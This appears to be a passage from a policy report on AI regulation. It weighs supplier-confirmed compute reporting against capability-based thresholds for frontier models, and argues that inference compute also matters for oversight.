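Confirmation from suppliers matters because a developer could otherwise understate its computing power by leaving a supplier out of its report. Contracts restrict what suppliers can tell others about their customers, so a law would have to override those terms for reports to the regulator. The law could exempt small cloud companies with little loss of accuracy if developers had to name every supplier.

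### Whether capability tests make the other figures unnecessary

Some critics would rather assess what a model can do than count operations or megawatts. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and update the definition as the technology changes. A model's capabilities are clearly better evidence than its training compute of whether it needs safeguards. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations that can help someone build a biological weapon needs them even though its total is below 10^26.

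Capability tests are less suitable for deciding who must report. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a dangerous result brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for one. They add that abilities are hardest to judge during training. Developers have less room to avoid finding out whether they must report if the threshold is set in operations or dollars.

No one can test a model without knowing that it exists. A yearly account would not name every internal model, but if it showed a large entry for experiments or abandoned runs, evaluators would know where to look for unnamed ones.

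Testing one copy of a model also reveals little about how many copies a developer can run. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute-threshold regime attaches a duty to inference. Suppose two developers have the same model and equally efficient chips. One uses 13 gigawatt-days a year to run it as a research agent, and the other uses 255. Their capability tests would give the same results, but the second could do about 20 times as much automated research.
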